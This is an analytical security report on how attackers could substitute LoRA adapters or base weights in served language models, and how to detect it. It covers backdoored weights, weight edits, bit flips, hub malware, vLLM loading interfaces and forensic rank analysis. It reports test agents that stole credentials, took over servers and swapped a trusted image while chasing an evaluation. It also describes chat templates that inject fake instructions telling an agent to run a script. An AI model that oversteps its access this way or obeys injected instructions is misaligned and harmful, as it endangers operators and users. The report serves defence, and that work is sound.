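The experiments so far retrained the base model, which can change any or all of its weights (up to eight billion in Llama 3.1 8B). Retraining gives an attacker the most freedom because it can teach a model to respond to a broad situation, use tools in a certain way or behave differently over a long conversation.

A targeted edit changes a few matrices. In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, an altered version of the open model GPT-J-6B. Its output named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, but its answers to other questions were normal. The false fact appeared whenever somebody asked about it, so this was misinformation on a narrow subject rather than a hidden trigger. *BadEdit* (2024) applied the same idea to backdoors. According to Cui and colleagues, the method treats the backdoor as a piece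 of knowledge to insert and makes a low-rank change to the feed-forward matrices of particular layers, using only a small amount of clean data.

A low-rank edit has the same mathematical form as a merged adapter. In Llama 3.1 8B, one feed-forward matrix holds about 0.7 per cent of the weights, so the attacker still has to replace or modify the large base file but can leave almost all of its contents the same. The finance adapter should therefore work as before, apart from the behaviour that the edit adds.

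The evidence that edits can carry a sophisticated backdoor is weaker. In the comparison described earlier, Li, Liu and colleagues found that direct weight edits were much less effective on modern models than on older ones. Cui and colleagues report that, after further fine-tuning, their persistent backdoor succeeded two to four times as often as earlier methods, including BadEdit. An attacker who edits the base after all training is over doesn't need the backdoor to survive fine-tuning, but still faces the lower effectiveness of edits on modern models.

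A memory fault is an even smaller change, in which electrical disturbance can flip individual bits in a memory chip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. *GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, showed that a program could flip bits in another program's data in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card. One flip could cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 per cent to below 1 per cent.

One flipped bit can do so much harm because of how computers store numbers. If a weight of 0.02 is stored in the common 16-bit format, flipping its least important bit changes it by about 0.000015, which has no noticeable effect. Flipping the most important bit of its exponent (the part that sets the number's magnitude) changes the weight to about 1,311. Every input that reaches this weight then produces an enormous value.

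Memory faults usually cause general damage rather than a selective backdoor. Making an assistant favour one supplier would require specific changes to specific weights, but where faults occur depends on which memory cells are vulnerable. Error-correcting memory also repairs most single flips. Unlike the other two kinds of alteration, memory faults leave the stored file correct and change only the copy that the server is using.

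### Why crude changes are easier to notice

Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to detect zeroed weights and random noise easily, partly because developers record a model's loss when they save snapshots of it during training. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on, so a sudden jump between consecutive snapshots would suggest tampering.

This works well for the organisation that trained the model. Weights stored at 16 bits are rarely exactly zero, so setting even 1 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's weights to zero would create about 80 million zeros. Noise strong enough to harm the model would also raise its loss, so an attacker would probably gain little from noise too weak to affect the loss.

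It works less well for the company with four assistants. The company downloaded its base and has no record of the loss during training, so it needs to take its own measurements when it approves the model. Quantization also produces both warning signs. With the scale of 0.02 from the earlier example, the software rounds every weight between −0.01 and 0.01 to zero. The earlier quantization experiments showed that rounding errors act like noise and can lower a genuine adapter's score. Because zeros and lower scores are not suspicious in themselves, the company has to compare the running model with the approved quantized version.

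A competently trained replacement avoids both signs because it is trained to keep the loss low. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, adapters trained on backdoored LLaMA scored between 95.6 and 96.1 per cent on ordinary film reviews. An adapter trained on a clean copy scored 96.0, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer it. Targeted edits can also leave most answers unchanged and needn't create any zeros. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, a short guide to this type of attack, warns that altered weights can cause silent, hard-to-detect misbehaviour. It rates the difficulty of the attack as moderate and the consequences as high.

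Banerjee and Aarne's claim is right about careless vandalism. A trained replacement can also be obvious, as the one with badly damaged coding ability shows, but this depends on how well the attacker does the work. A company can reasonably treat a drop in quality as a warning, but steady quality isn't evidence that the base weights are genuine.

### One base under every adapter

On a hosted service, an altered base model affects every customer who uses it, with or without an adapter. A customer who checks their own adapter will find it intact.

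The same trigger might work less well under some adapters, and a backdoor that misuses an email tool is harmless in an assistant without one. Limited evidence suggests that a backdoor can carry over between quite different tasks. In Luong and Chen's grammar experiment, the base model had acquired its backdoor from film reviews, and the new adapter learned to judge grammar. The backdoor still succeeded at least 99.8 per cent of the time in all six combinations of model and trigger. However, both tasks involved choosing between two labels, so the attacker's preferred label could carry over more easily than a backdoor could between a legal assistant and a coding assistant, which have much less in common.

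Wider reach also gives people more chances to notice the attack, but the signs may be spread too thinly for any one customer to recognize. Suppose a thousand customers each send a thousand requests a day, and the backdoor fires by accident once in 100,000 requests. The service produces ten strange answers a day, but each customer sees one roughly every hundred days and will probably dismiss it as an ordinary mistake. The operator could notice the pattern only by grouping reports from different customers by base model, since grouping them by adapter would show nothing unusual.

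Sharing a base simplifies the repair in one respect, because an operator with a genuine copy can restore it and remove the alteration for everyone at once. Adapters made before the attack then run on the weights they were trained with. Adapters made while the altered base was in service are fitted to the attacker's weights, so the operator has to test them on the restored base and retrain any that do badly. Xu and colleagues give an example of 2,000 adapters that each take about four hours to train on one NVIDIA A100 graphics card. Retraining all of them would take about 8,000 hours on one such card.

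## What an attacker needs in order to substitute either component

To substitute an adapter or a base, an attacker has to make a malicious component that works and then get the company's system to load it. When the base is an open-weight model, getting the component loaded is usually much harder than making it, because the attacker can make it on their own computer.

### Making a component that works

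To train an adapter, the attacker runs text through the base model, measures the error in the output, and works backwards through the base weights to find how A and B should change. This requires the base weights or a very close copy. If the base is open-weight, the attacker can download the same files the company uses, then train and test adapters as often as they like without accessing the company's systems. Training can take only minutes, as it did for Red Hat's demonstration adapter.

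The attacker also needs to know which adapters the server accepts. In vLLM, the operator sets a maximum rank for adapters and can restrict them to certain matrices. An adapter trained on all seven matrices loses part of its update if the server applies adapters to only one or two. The approved adapter's configuration file lists its rank and matrices, so an attacker who has copied that adapter already knows what the server accepts.

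Altering a base takes more storage and usually more computing than altering an adapter, and the altered base has to stay close enough to the original for the company's adapters to keep working. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the 84 MB adapter from our earlier example would transfer in less than a second, while a 100 GB base would take more than 13 minutes. Someone watching the network is much more likely to notice the base transfer.

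The adapter attacks in earlier sections all used open-weight bases, so how they compare with attacks on closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, can only be inferred. Without the weights, an attacker can't calculate how to adjust A and B, and an adapter trained on another model is unlikely to work. The attacker would first have to steal the weights or get into the developer's training systems. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface that never reveals the weights. Someone who took over a customer's account could try to create a malicious version through that interface, but the developer could inspect the training examples.

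Secrecy protects a closed model mainly against outsiders. Someone who can overwrite the weights in the developer's storage can probably read them too, so they could copy the weights, alter them and put them back. The same is true of a private model that a company has fine-tuned from an open base.

### Where a replacement can enter

RAND lists compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials, weak isolation and tampered packaging among the routes to a manipulated model. It considers such attacks easier than before because public repositories have grown and users often can't verify where a model came from. For the company with four assistants, these routes give an attacker six points of entry. The table's row on the runtime interface is based on vLLM's documentation, and the other rows are inferred from how such systems ordinarily work.

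| Point of entry | Permission needed | When a new adapter takes effect | When a new base takes effect | Trace | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher account or hub | The publisher's access token, or just a new account with a similar name | Next download, which can happen without a restart | Next download and restart | New version in the repository's history | Private copy with a recorded hash |
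| Private artifact store | Write access to the store | Next load | Restart | Access log, changed hash | Only the release process can write |
| Deployment configuration | Permission to change the server's settings | Usually at a restart | Restart | Changed settings and a deployment record | Second reviewer, automatic checks |
| Runtime loading interface | Network access and, for adapters, the API key if the operator has set one | At once | At once, if the server accepts weight updates | A line in the request log, perhaps a changed list of models | Leave it off, block it at the network |
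| Host | Write access to files, or control of the serving process | Next load for a file, at once in memory | Restart for a file, at once in memory | Changed file, or nothing on disk | Read-only storage, few administrators |
| Insider | The person's normal permissions | Depends on the route | Depends on the route | Records that look like routine work | Approval by a second person |

Replacing the base weights usually requires a server restart that replacing an adapter doesn't, which gives the company one more chance to notice the swap. This helps only a little, because servers also restart for ordinary reasons such as software updates, and a patient attacker can wait for one.

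### Public hubs

An outsider needs only a free hub account to publish a model under a name that resembles a trusted one and wait for somebody to download it. To change a repository that people already use, they need its owner's access token, a string that works like a password. Some people leave these tokens in public view. According to OpenAI's report on the July 2026 intrusion discussed below, one of its AI agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a single public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access.

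How soon the company runs an altered version depends on how it downloads its models. Red Hat warns that if a server pulls an adapter from a public hub whenever it starts, any change to the repository goes live without the company deploying anything. It also warns against requesting the "latest" version, because that label can later point to a different file.

With an optional vLLM plugin, an attacker doesn't even need the server to restart. When a request names an adapter that the server hasn't loaded, the plugin downloads it from Hugging Face. The operator must list the repositories the plugin may use, so an attacker would need to compromise one of them. vLLM's documentation describes remote downloading as insecure and advises against it in production.

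The company can close this route by downloading each component once, recording its hash and serving its own copy. This doesn't help if the first download was malicious, but it stops a publisher, or someone with the publisher's token, from later changing the model the company serves.

### Malicious uploads found on Hugging Face

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that detects and redacts personal information. By 7 May, a copycat called Open-OSS/privacy-filter had become the top trending repository on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the uploader copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

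The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two automatically generated patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository. The Hacker News (2026) reports that further analysis found six more repositories with a similar script.

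This attack exploited people's trust in a publisher's name. The harm came from the script, and the attacker didn't need to train anything. Hala Ali reported two smaller cases that followed the same pattern, with files disguised as weights. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository that offered a supposed Qwen2 base model in March. The model was actually a 10 KB file of code that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026), from May, describes files named like LoRA weights that searched the computer for sensitive data as soon as somebody loaded them.

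Both of Ali's files used pickle, an older format that can carry executable code as well as numbers. Safetensors, which most adapters now use, was designed to prevent this. A backdoor in the weights works equally well in either format because it consists of ordinary numbers.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones. They had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, puts the figure at 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had removed all five on 29 November. These are download counts, so the number of people affected may be lower.

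All five repositories used GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, in which one file holds the weights and the chat template. Two accounts had uploaded them:

- Mir2k published two models with a Windows program for remote control appended after the weights, where the software that loads the model never looks. On 26 November, it changed both chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack the program.
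- timdedid published three models whose chat templates watched for a phrase in the user's message. When the phrase appeared, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script.

The trigger in the timdedid models was in the template, so a genuine base model would have received the same fake instruction. Because the models had a trigger and a hidden behaviour, a user could easily have thought their weights were backdoored. Düzgün's tool repairs such files without changing the weights. A company that verified only its weights would have missed both attacks.

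The scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes. A learned backdoor has neither and would have passed, so the rate of five in 3.27 million doesn't measure how many models on the hub have backdoored weights. The rate also depends heavily on what a scanner counts. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security firm that works with Hugging Face to scan models, had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is over one model in a hundred, but labeling an issue suspicious takes much less evidence than confirming malware.

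These cases show that attackers use public hubs and can get people to download their files. None involved a working adapter or base model with malicious behaviour in its weights. Scanners are much better at finding malicious code than at finding malicious learned behaviour, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

An attacker inside the hub's own systems could in principle change a popular model without stealing its publisher's token. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation and thought Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

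The incident reports contain no finding that anyone altered a model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications it hosts for users), and says the company checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the evaluation, and that no other customer-facing models were affected.

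OpenAI reports that the agents modified one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and proposed adding the change to the main code, but the change never reached a release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls the reassuring results "bounded findings", because finding no unauthorised packages doesn't prove that nobody had write access. The caution is fair, but it isn't evidence of a substitution. A company that had recorded the hashes of its models before July could check its own files for substitution in a few minutes.

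### Private artifact stores

After downloading the base and training its adapters, the company keeps them in a private store, such as a cloud storage bucket or a package registry. Anyone who can write to the store can replace the finance adapter with a file of the same name. The server reads the new file the next time it loads the adapter, and the application still requests "finance-assistant".

Engineers often have write access to the store for convenience, so an attacker who steals an engineer's password can write to it too. The best restriction is to let only the automated release process write to the store and to give the server read-only access. The store's access log should show who wrote the file, provided the company has turned logging on and kept the logs where the attacker can't edit them.

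An attacker may not need write access to the trusted file. During the July events, an agent substituted a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) in Artifactory, the package store where OpenAI keeps local copies of outside software. The agent exploited an unknown flaw to make Artifactory save an image from an outside account under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any other workload pulled or ran the image.

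The substituted file was a container image, so this is direct evidence about stores and names but only indirect evidence about weights. Still, a model server that requested an adapter by name from a store with a similar flaw would be exposed in the same way. If the server checked the file against a hash recorded outside the store, it could reject the substitute whatever its name.

### Deployment configuration and the visible code change

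The deployment configuration specifies which base the server loads, which adapters it offers and where to find them. Somebody who can edit it can point "finance-assistant" at a different file without changing any approved one. The server usually has to restart before the edit takes effect, and if the company keeps the configuration under version control, the history shows the edit with a name and a date.

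Trend Micro's *This Is How Your LLM Gets Compromised* argues that a malicious adapter "often requires a visible code change in the application" to load it, while altered core weights require none. If this is true, adapter substitution would be easier to discover in this respect.

The claim is right when the company has approved no adapter. The operator has to enable adapters on a vLLM server, something has to tell the server where the new one is, and requests have to name it. A company that reviews changes to its application and its server settings therefore has several chances to catch the addition. (In one special case, the application can stay the same. vLLM lets an operator register a default adapter for audio or images, and the server then applies it automatically to such input, but this still requires a change to the settings.)

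The claim is wrong when the attacker replaces an approved adapter. The application already requests "finance-assistant" and the configuration already points to the adapter's location, so the attacker can put a different file there without changing either. An attacker can also replace the base without editing any code. The company with four assistants updates its adapters routinely, so an attacker has little reason to add a fifth instead of replacing one of the four.

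Trend Micro also calls file-hash checks useless against malicious adapters, because the base model stays unchanged. This is true only if the company deploying the model hashes the base but not the adapters.

When a change goes through the configuration, the company can require a second person to approve it and have software reject forbidden settings. Red Hat describes policies that check a server's settings when engineers build it and again when they deploy it, and can stop a server with a forbidden setting from starting. These policies don't inspect an adapter's contents, so they don't protect the private store.

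### Loading adapters while the server runs

vLLM can load adapters without a restart if the operator enables adapters and turns on a separate setting for runtime updates, which is off by default. vLLM's *Security* page advises against using this setting in any deployment that untrusted clients can reach. Operators who need it should limit the loading interface to trusted administrators. Red Hat quotes a stricter comment in vLLM's source code, which says the setting is for local development only.

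Red Hat nevertheless says that the setting isn't unusual in production, because teams copy configurations from development without reviewing them. It gives no count, and it sells software that blocks the setting. The explanation is plausible, but how often this happens remains unknown.

Once runtime loading is on, the API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request, provides limited protection. According to vLLM's documentation, the same key covers both asking a question and loading an adapter, so the finance department's chat program holds a credential that could also replace its own adapter. Red Hat gives three examples of how an attacker could reach the interface: a compromised program on the same network, a developer account with too many permissions, or a hijacked build system. The usual remedy is a reverse proxy, a server in front of vLLM that forwards only the kinds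 of request users need.

The base weights have weaker protection here than the adapters. vLLM has an interface for updating the model's weights, intended for reinforcement learning, in which a training program repeatedly sends new weights to the server. The documentation lists it among the interfaces that need no key, even when the operator has set one. A server not set up for such training may not accept an update, but the documentation lists weight updates among the things an attacker who can reach the server could do. The reverse proxy should block this interface too.

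Red Hat reproduced the originsec demonstration by loading the malicious adapter into a running server, and it concludes that an attacker who reaches the loading interface gains full control. But adding an adapter to a server doesn't by itself change the answers employees get. In the demonstration, the test program requested the malicious adapter by its own name, and employees whose requests name "finance-assistant" would have kept using the approved adapter. To affect them, the attacker has to replace the adapter under its existing name, which vLLM supports through in-place loading, or change what the application requests.

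The replacement leaves few traces. Red Hat found only an ordinary log entry for a successful web request, and unloading the adapter returned the server to its original state. Red Hat's claim that nothing persists is slightly overstated, because the server had to read the adapter from a location that investigators could search.

vLLM can also list the models it is serving. For each adapter, the list can show its name, its base model and its location, but the documentation's example contains no hash of the weights. Comparing the list with an approved version would reveal a new name or location, but it wouldn't reveal different weights loaded from the old location. Red Hat recommends an alert when the list changes unexpectedly, and another when an unfamiliar machine contacts the server. It would also help to record every load request on a separate machine, since an adapter may be present only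 briefly.

The simplest control is to leave runtime loading off and list the approved adapters when the server starts. The company then gives up quick updates, which were part of the appeal of separate adapters, but it might reasonably accept a restart every few weeks.

The plugins that search for adapters automatically create a subtler risk. They can search a local folder, cloud storage or Hugging Face, and if the operator sets up several, vLLM uses the first match it finds. An attacker who can write to one of those places and send the model an ordinary query may then be able to get an adapter loaded. An operator who uses these plugins has to protect every source as carefully as the approved store.

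### The host

An attacker who controls the serving machine can replace the adapter or base weight files on disk, or change the weights in memory. A replaced file takes effect when the server next loads it. A change in memory takes effect immediately, and checking the stored file won't reveal it because that file is unaltered. However, the change is lost when the server restarts, and the attacker has to make it again for it to persist.

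Some routes to this control are specific to model servers. vLLM keeps compiled code and other files in cache folders and loads them without a cryptographic check. Some of these files can run arbitrary code, so someone who can write to the folders may be able to take over the server process, and with it the weights in memory. Large models often run across several machines, and according to vLLM's documentation, the traffic between them is insecure by default. The underlying software sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. The vLLM project recommends putting these machines on an isolated network and letting only the server's account write to the cache.

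OpenAI reports that in the July breach, its agents went from running code in one Hugging Face worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They started in a system that processes datasets, so a company that protects only its model servers may overlook the machine an attacker enters through.

An attacker with this much access has simpler options than substituting weights, such as editing the chat template, reading employees' messages directly or rewriting the model's answers. Malicious weights are more attractive if the attacker can put them in the store from which the company rebuilds its servers, because they then survive when the company wipes the host. Read-only storage and a small number of administrators reduce the risk, and hardware attestation can help show what the machine loaded.

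### Insiders and other attackers

An engineer whose job includes installing adapters already has the permissions that an outsider would have to steal. A malicious installation by that engineer may look exactly like a legitimate one. The company can require a second person to approve each release and prevent either person from writing to the store alone. This also protects against an outsider who has stolen one employee's password.

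Such a rule is less effective against senior managers. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They also worry about junior researchers, who work directly with the weights and attract less attention. They rate insider attacks as moderately likely overall and consider the threat of prosecution some deterrent.

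Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. Governments have the money, the motives and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, though they risk retaliation if someone traces the attack to them. For a closed model, they may also be among the few outsiders able to steal the weights. Terrorist organisations have far less money and skill, and Banerjee and Aarne expect them to try crude attacks such as poisoning public datasets. Evidence from Hugging Face suggests such a group could also upload a file under a misleading name.

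Misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, are also on the list. Banerjee and Aarne fear that such an agent could pass on its goals by tampering with its successor's training. They thought that current models probably lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to do this. The technical part of that judgement seems out of date after the July events, in which OpenAI's agents stole credentials, took over servers and substituted a trusted component in a store. But those agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks, according to OpenAI, which had deliberately disabled some of its safeguards for the tests. A company that gives a coding agent permission to deploy software should treat it as an insider, whatever its goals.

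Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main attackers, arguing that corrupting a model takes more skill than ransomware or data theft and earns less. They consider one profitable scheme, in which an attacker biases the models that financial firms use and trades ahead of the resulting advice. But the attacker couldn't be sure how the advice would move prices, would have to time the trades carefully and might attract regulators' attention.

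The hub cases fit this argument fairly well, because those attackers chose ordinary malware that could steal passwords or control a computer. The argument is weaker for a company whose finance assistant can approve invoices. Banerjee and Aarne were writing about the most advanced models, which are difficult to attack and offer only indirect profit. An adapter for a small open-weight base costs almost nothing to train, and the attacker could profit from a single false invoice. Getting the adapter loaded is still difficult, but a criminal could bribe an employee or buy a stolen password, as criminals already do in other kinds of fraud.

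## How substituting a component differs from replacing the full model

Someone who can write to the company's model store could replace the finance adapter, the base model that all four adapters share, or the complete model served as "finance-assistant". Any of these replacements could make the assistant approve the same false invoice, but they differ in what the attacker has to build and what an investigator can find afterwards. The sizes in the table are for Llama 3.1 8B and the rank-16 adapter from the earlier example.

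| | Adapter substitution | Base substitution | Full-model replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data moved | 84 MB | Up to 16 GB | The whole new model, or 16 GB if it has the same design |
| Training cost | Minutes to hours on one graphics card | A quick edit of a few matrices, or longer retraining | None for a downloaded model, moderate for a retrained copy of the original, very high for a new model trained to imitate it |
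| Knowledge of the original | The base weights, the adapter's task and the settings the server accepts | The base weights and, ideally, the adapters in use | The original's weights, or enough of its answers to imitate it |
| Need to match abilities and style | Mainly on the adapter's own task | Close enough for the existing adapters to work | On everything users ask, unless the attacker starts from the original |
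| Users affected | Users of one adapter | Users of every adapter on that base | Everyone whose requests go to the replaced model |
| Ease of reversal | Unload the adapter or restore a small file | Restore a large file, restart, and retest any adapters trained in the meantime | Restore the original and restart |
| Evidence left behind | Changed adapter hash, unchanged base hash | Changed base hash, unchanged adapter hashes | Changed model hash, and perhaps changes in configuration, speed and memory use |

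Even 16 GB takes only minutes to copy, so the difference in size matters much less than the need to match the original's behaviour.

### What a replacement inherits

Suppose an employee asks the finance assistant for a polite email in German, and the malicious adapter adds almost nothing for that request. The same base weights as before then produce the answer, with the same grammar, tone and refusals, so the attacker doesn't have to teach the model any of these. The attacker only has to match what the genuine adapter contributed, such as the company's rules for invoices.

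An unrelated complete model retains nothing from the original, so to pass for it, the replacement must be able to write German emails, read long contracts and produce tool calls in the format the company's software expects. Its answers must also be about as long as the original's and sound similar, even for requests the attacker never anticipated.

In experiments on detecting cheaper substitute models, the detection rate depended heavily on the substitute's origin. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies simulated a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but sent a tenth of its requests to another model. The audit measured how improbable each answer was under a trusted copy of the claimed model. With 200 short answers, it flagged the service essentially every time when the substitute was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from a different developer. The rate fell to 83 per cent for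 a smaller model from the same family, and to 33 or 42 per cent, depending on the provider, for Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same size. With longer answers and default settings, the audit caught the previous release 69 per cent of the time from one provider and never from the other. A full replacement changes every answer instead of one in ten, so it should be easier to detect, but the substitutes would probably rank in the same order.

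An attacker who has the original model's weights can avoid most of the difficulty of imitating it by retraining a copy. Trend Micro notes that a model altered by unauthorised retraining descends directly from the original and may therefore seem plausible at first. Imitation is mainly a problem for attackers who can't get the weights, as with a closed model. For attackers who have them, full replacement and base substitution involve nearly the same work, except that base substitution must also leave the company's adapters working.

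Attaching an adapter can weaken a model's existing abilities even when the base file is intact. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, then tested it on common sense, pronoun resolution and school science. After training on programming instructions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41 per cent on these tests, and a model with a rank-64 adapter averaged 51 per cent. But after training on mathematics, models with rank-256 adapters had lost nearly as much as the fully fine-tuned ones.

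### What a separate adapter gives the defender

Keeping an adapter separate from the base makes it easy to isolate as well as easy to replace. If the finance assistant approves a suspicious invoice, an engineer can submit the same invoice to the base alone and to the base with the adapter. If only the base with the adapter approves it, the adapter is at least part of the cause. The engineer can also examine the adapter's 42 million parameters directly, or unload it while the other three assistants keep running. The finance department loses its specialised assistant in the meantime, but nobody has to rebuild anything.

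An attacker's change to a base or complete model can't be switched off in this way, because it is spread through billions of weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks. The only way to isolate the change is to subtract a trusted copy of the weights. According to Trend Micro, file hashes also reveal retraining only if a trusted baseline exists. For an open-weight base, the company can download the official files again. If it fully fine-tuned its own private model and kept no protected copy, it may have nothing to compare the running model with.

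These advantages assume that it is clear which kind of change the attacker made. Four cases show where the categories blur.

### An adapter merged into the base

In the earlier two-dimensional example, W was the identity matrix, A the row (0, 1) and B the column (3, 0). With semicolons between the rows, merging gives

W + BA = [1 0; 0 1] + [0 3; 0 0] = [1 3; 0 1]

The stored matrix is now [1 3; 0 1], and no adapter file remains. The outputs are the same as before, since (1, 0) still gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) still gives (3, 1).

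An investigator with a trusted copy of W can subtract it:

[1 3; 0 1] − [1 0; 0 1] = [0 3; 0 0]

Both rows of the result are multiples of (0, 1), so it has rank 1. The investigator can write it as the column (3, 0) times the row (0, 1), or as the column (1, 0) times the row (0, 3). Subtraction therefore recovers the product BA but not the A and B that the attacker trained. This matters little, because only the product affects the output.

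Merging a rank-r adapter generally changes each matrix by a difference of rank at most r. For example, merging a rank-16 adapter into Llama's 4,096-by-4,096 query matrix leaves a difference with at most 16 nonzero singular values out of 4,096. Full fine-tuning usually leaves many more. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compared two instruction-tuned models, gemma-2b-it and mistral-7b-it, with their pretrained versions and found differences of full or nearly full rank in every matrix except Gemma's token table. Biderman and colleagues found that further training on code changed Llama-2's matrices by differences with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

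The rank of the difference can therefore suggest how somebody made a change, but not whether they had permission. The company's genuine finance adapter also produces a rank-16 difference, and a targeted edit of the base weights can too.

An investigator who lacks the original base can still compare two merged models. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, note that if both models share a base, subtracting one from the other cancels it. If the company merged a rank-16 finance adapter into one copy of the base and a rank-16 law adapter into another, the two models should differ by a matrix of rank at most 32. The researchers used such differences to estimate the ranks of merged adapters and were right in all of the hundreds of combinations they tried. When they mixed an image model built on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with others built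 on version 1.5, they could identify it because it differed from each of the others by a full-rank matrix.

With enough merged models, they could reconstruct the shared base. They present this as an attack because it can undo safety training that a developer added through LoRA. The reconstruction took 5 merged models for Stable Diffusion and 8 to 12 for the language model Mistral 7B. A defender who had lost the original could try the same method, but the company's four assistants would probably be too few. The method recovers whatever the merged models have in common, so if an attacker altered the base before the company merged any adapters into it, the reconstruction would include the alteration.

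### How rounding blurs the difference

The limit on rank holds only before the software rounds the merged weights for storage. The numbers a computer can store are farther apart when they are large, so the same update may change a small weight but leave a large one unchanged.

Suppose an adapter adds 0.3 to all four weights of a 2-by-2 matrix, which is a rank-1 update. The two diagonal weights are small and are stored in steps of 0.5, while the other two are larger and are stored in steps of 1. Rounding turns 0.3 into 0.5 on the diagonal and into 0 elsewhere, so the stored difference is [0.5 0; 0 0.5], which has rank 2.

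Rounding can remove most of a very small update. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) merged an adapter into NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 and stored the result in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Only 2.6 per cent of the adapted weights changed, and the stored change was 34 per cent as large as the intended update. It also differed in direction, scoring about 0.26 against the intended update on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they merged the same adapter into NVIDIA's compressed release, 7 per cent of the intended update remained, and the weights stored at 4 bits did not change at all.

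Rounding during a merge can also have a large effect on behaviour. Sandha and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter for agents that work at a command line. Once merged, it scored 63.5 on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 63.3 for the unmodified model in the same setup. An adapter trained with the rounding included in every step scored 69.1. In *Sol-H3* (2026), which concerns a video model, merging an adapter into BF16 weights changed the first step of generation by 35 per cent compared with keeping the adapter separate. Storing the merged weights at 32 bits reduced this to 6 per cent.

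An adapter kept separate may not take full effect either. Sandha and colleagues found that, on a smaller model of the same family, the serving software applied the adapter at only 0.4 to 0.5 times its strength because it added the correction to an output it had already rounded. With an earlier adapter for the 120-billion-parameter model, the software skipped 80 of the 232 matrices the adapter modified and reported no error.

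Rounding is not a dependable defence against malicious adapters. Sandha and colleagues deliberately made a tiny update, which changed the stored weights by about 0.003 per cent of their overall size. The share that survived rounding grew from 7 per cent near the start of training to 38 per cent at the end. An attacker who doesn't care about size can make a larger update, and the backdoors in *LoRATK* survived merging well. For larger updates, an investigator should also find r singular values that stand out clearly from the rounding errors, even though the exact rank is higher.

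### An adapter of very high rank

An adapter's file format doesn't force it to be a small change. For Llama's query matrix, a rank-2,048 adapter already has as many parameters as the matrix itself. At rank 4,096, the adapter is twice as large as the matrix and can turn it into any other matrix of the same shape. If the attacker wants the matrix M, they choose BA = M − W, and the base weights cancel:

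W + (M − W) = M

Doing this for all seven matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers would take about 9.7 billion parameters, or 19.5 GB, which is more than the base model. Only the token tables and some small normalisation parameters of the approved model would remain in use. The server would record an adapter substitution, and the base file would still match its approved hash, but employees would be using a different model. The attacker would also lose the main benefit of an adapter, because they would again have to imitate all of the original model's behaviour.

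A server's limit on rank should normally prevent this, and anyone who looked at the file size would notice a 19.5 GB adapter. A rank-256 adapter, which would take up about 1.3 GB on Llama 3.1 8B, is a more realistic concern. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming instructions at several ranks and compared the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Training method | HumanEval score |
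|---|---|
| Rank-16 adapter | 35.8% |
| Rank-64 adapter | 41.7% |
| Rank-256 adapter | 49.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 49.7% |

The adapters were trained for four passes over the data and the fully fine-tuned model for eight. At rank 256, the adapter matched full fine-tuning on this task. It fell short when trained on 20 billion tokens of raw code, scoring 22.4 per cent against 26.3 per cent for full fine-tuning. The difference between an adapter and a replacement model narrows gradually as the rank rises, because the attacker can change more and may inherit less from the original model.

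### A provider that serves a cheaper model

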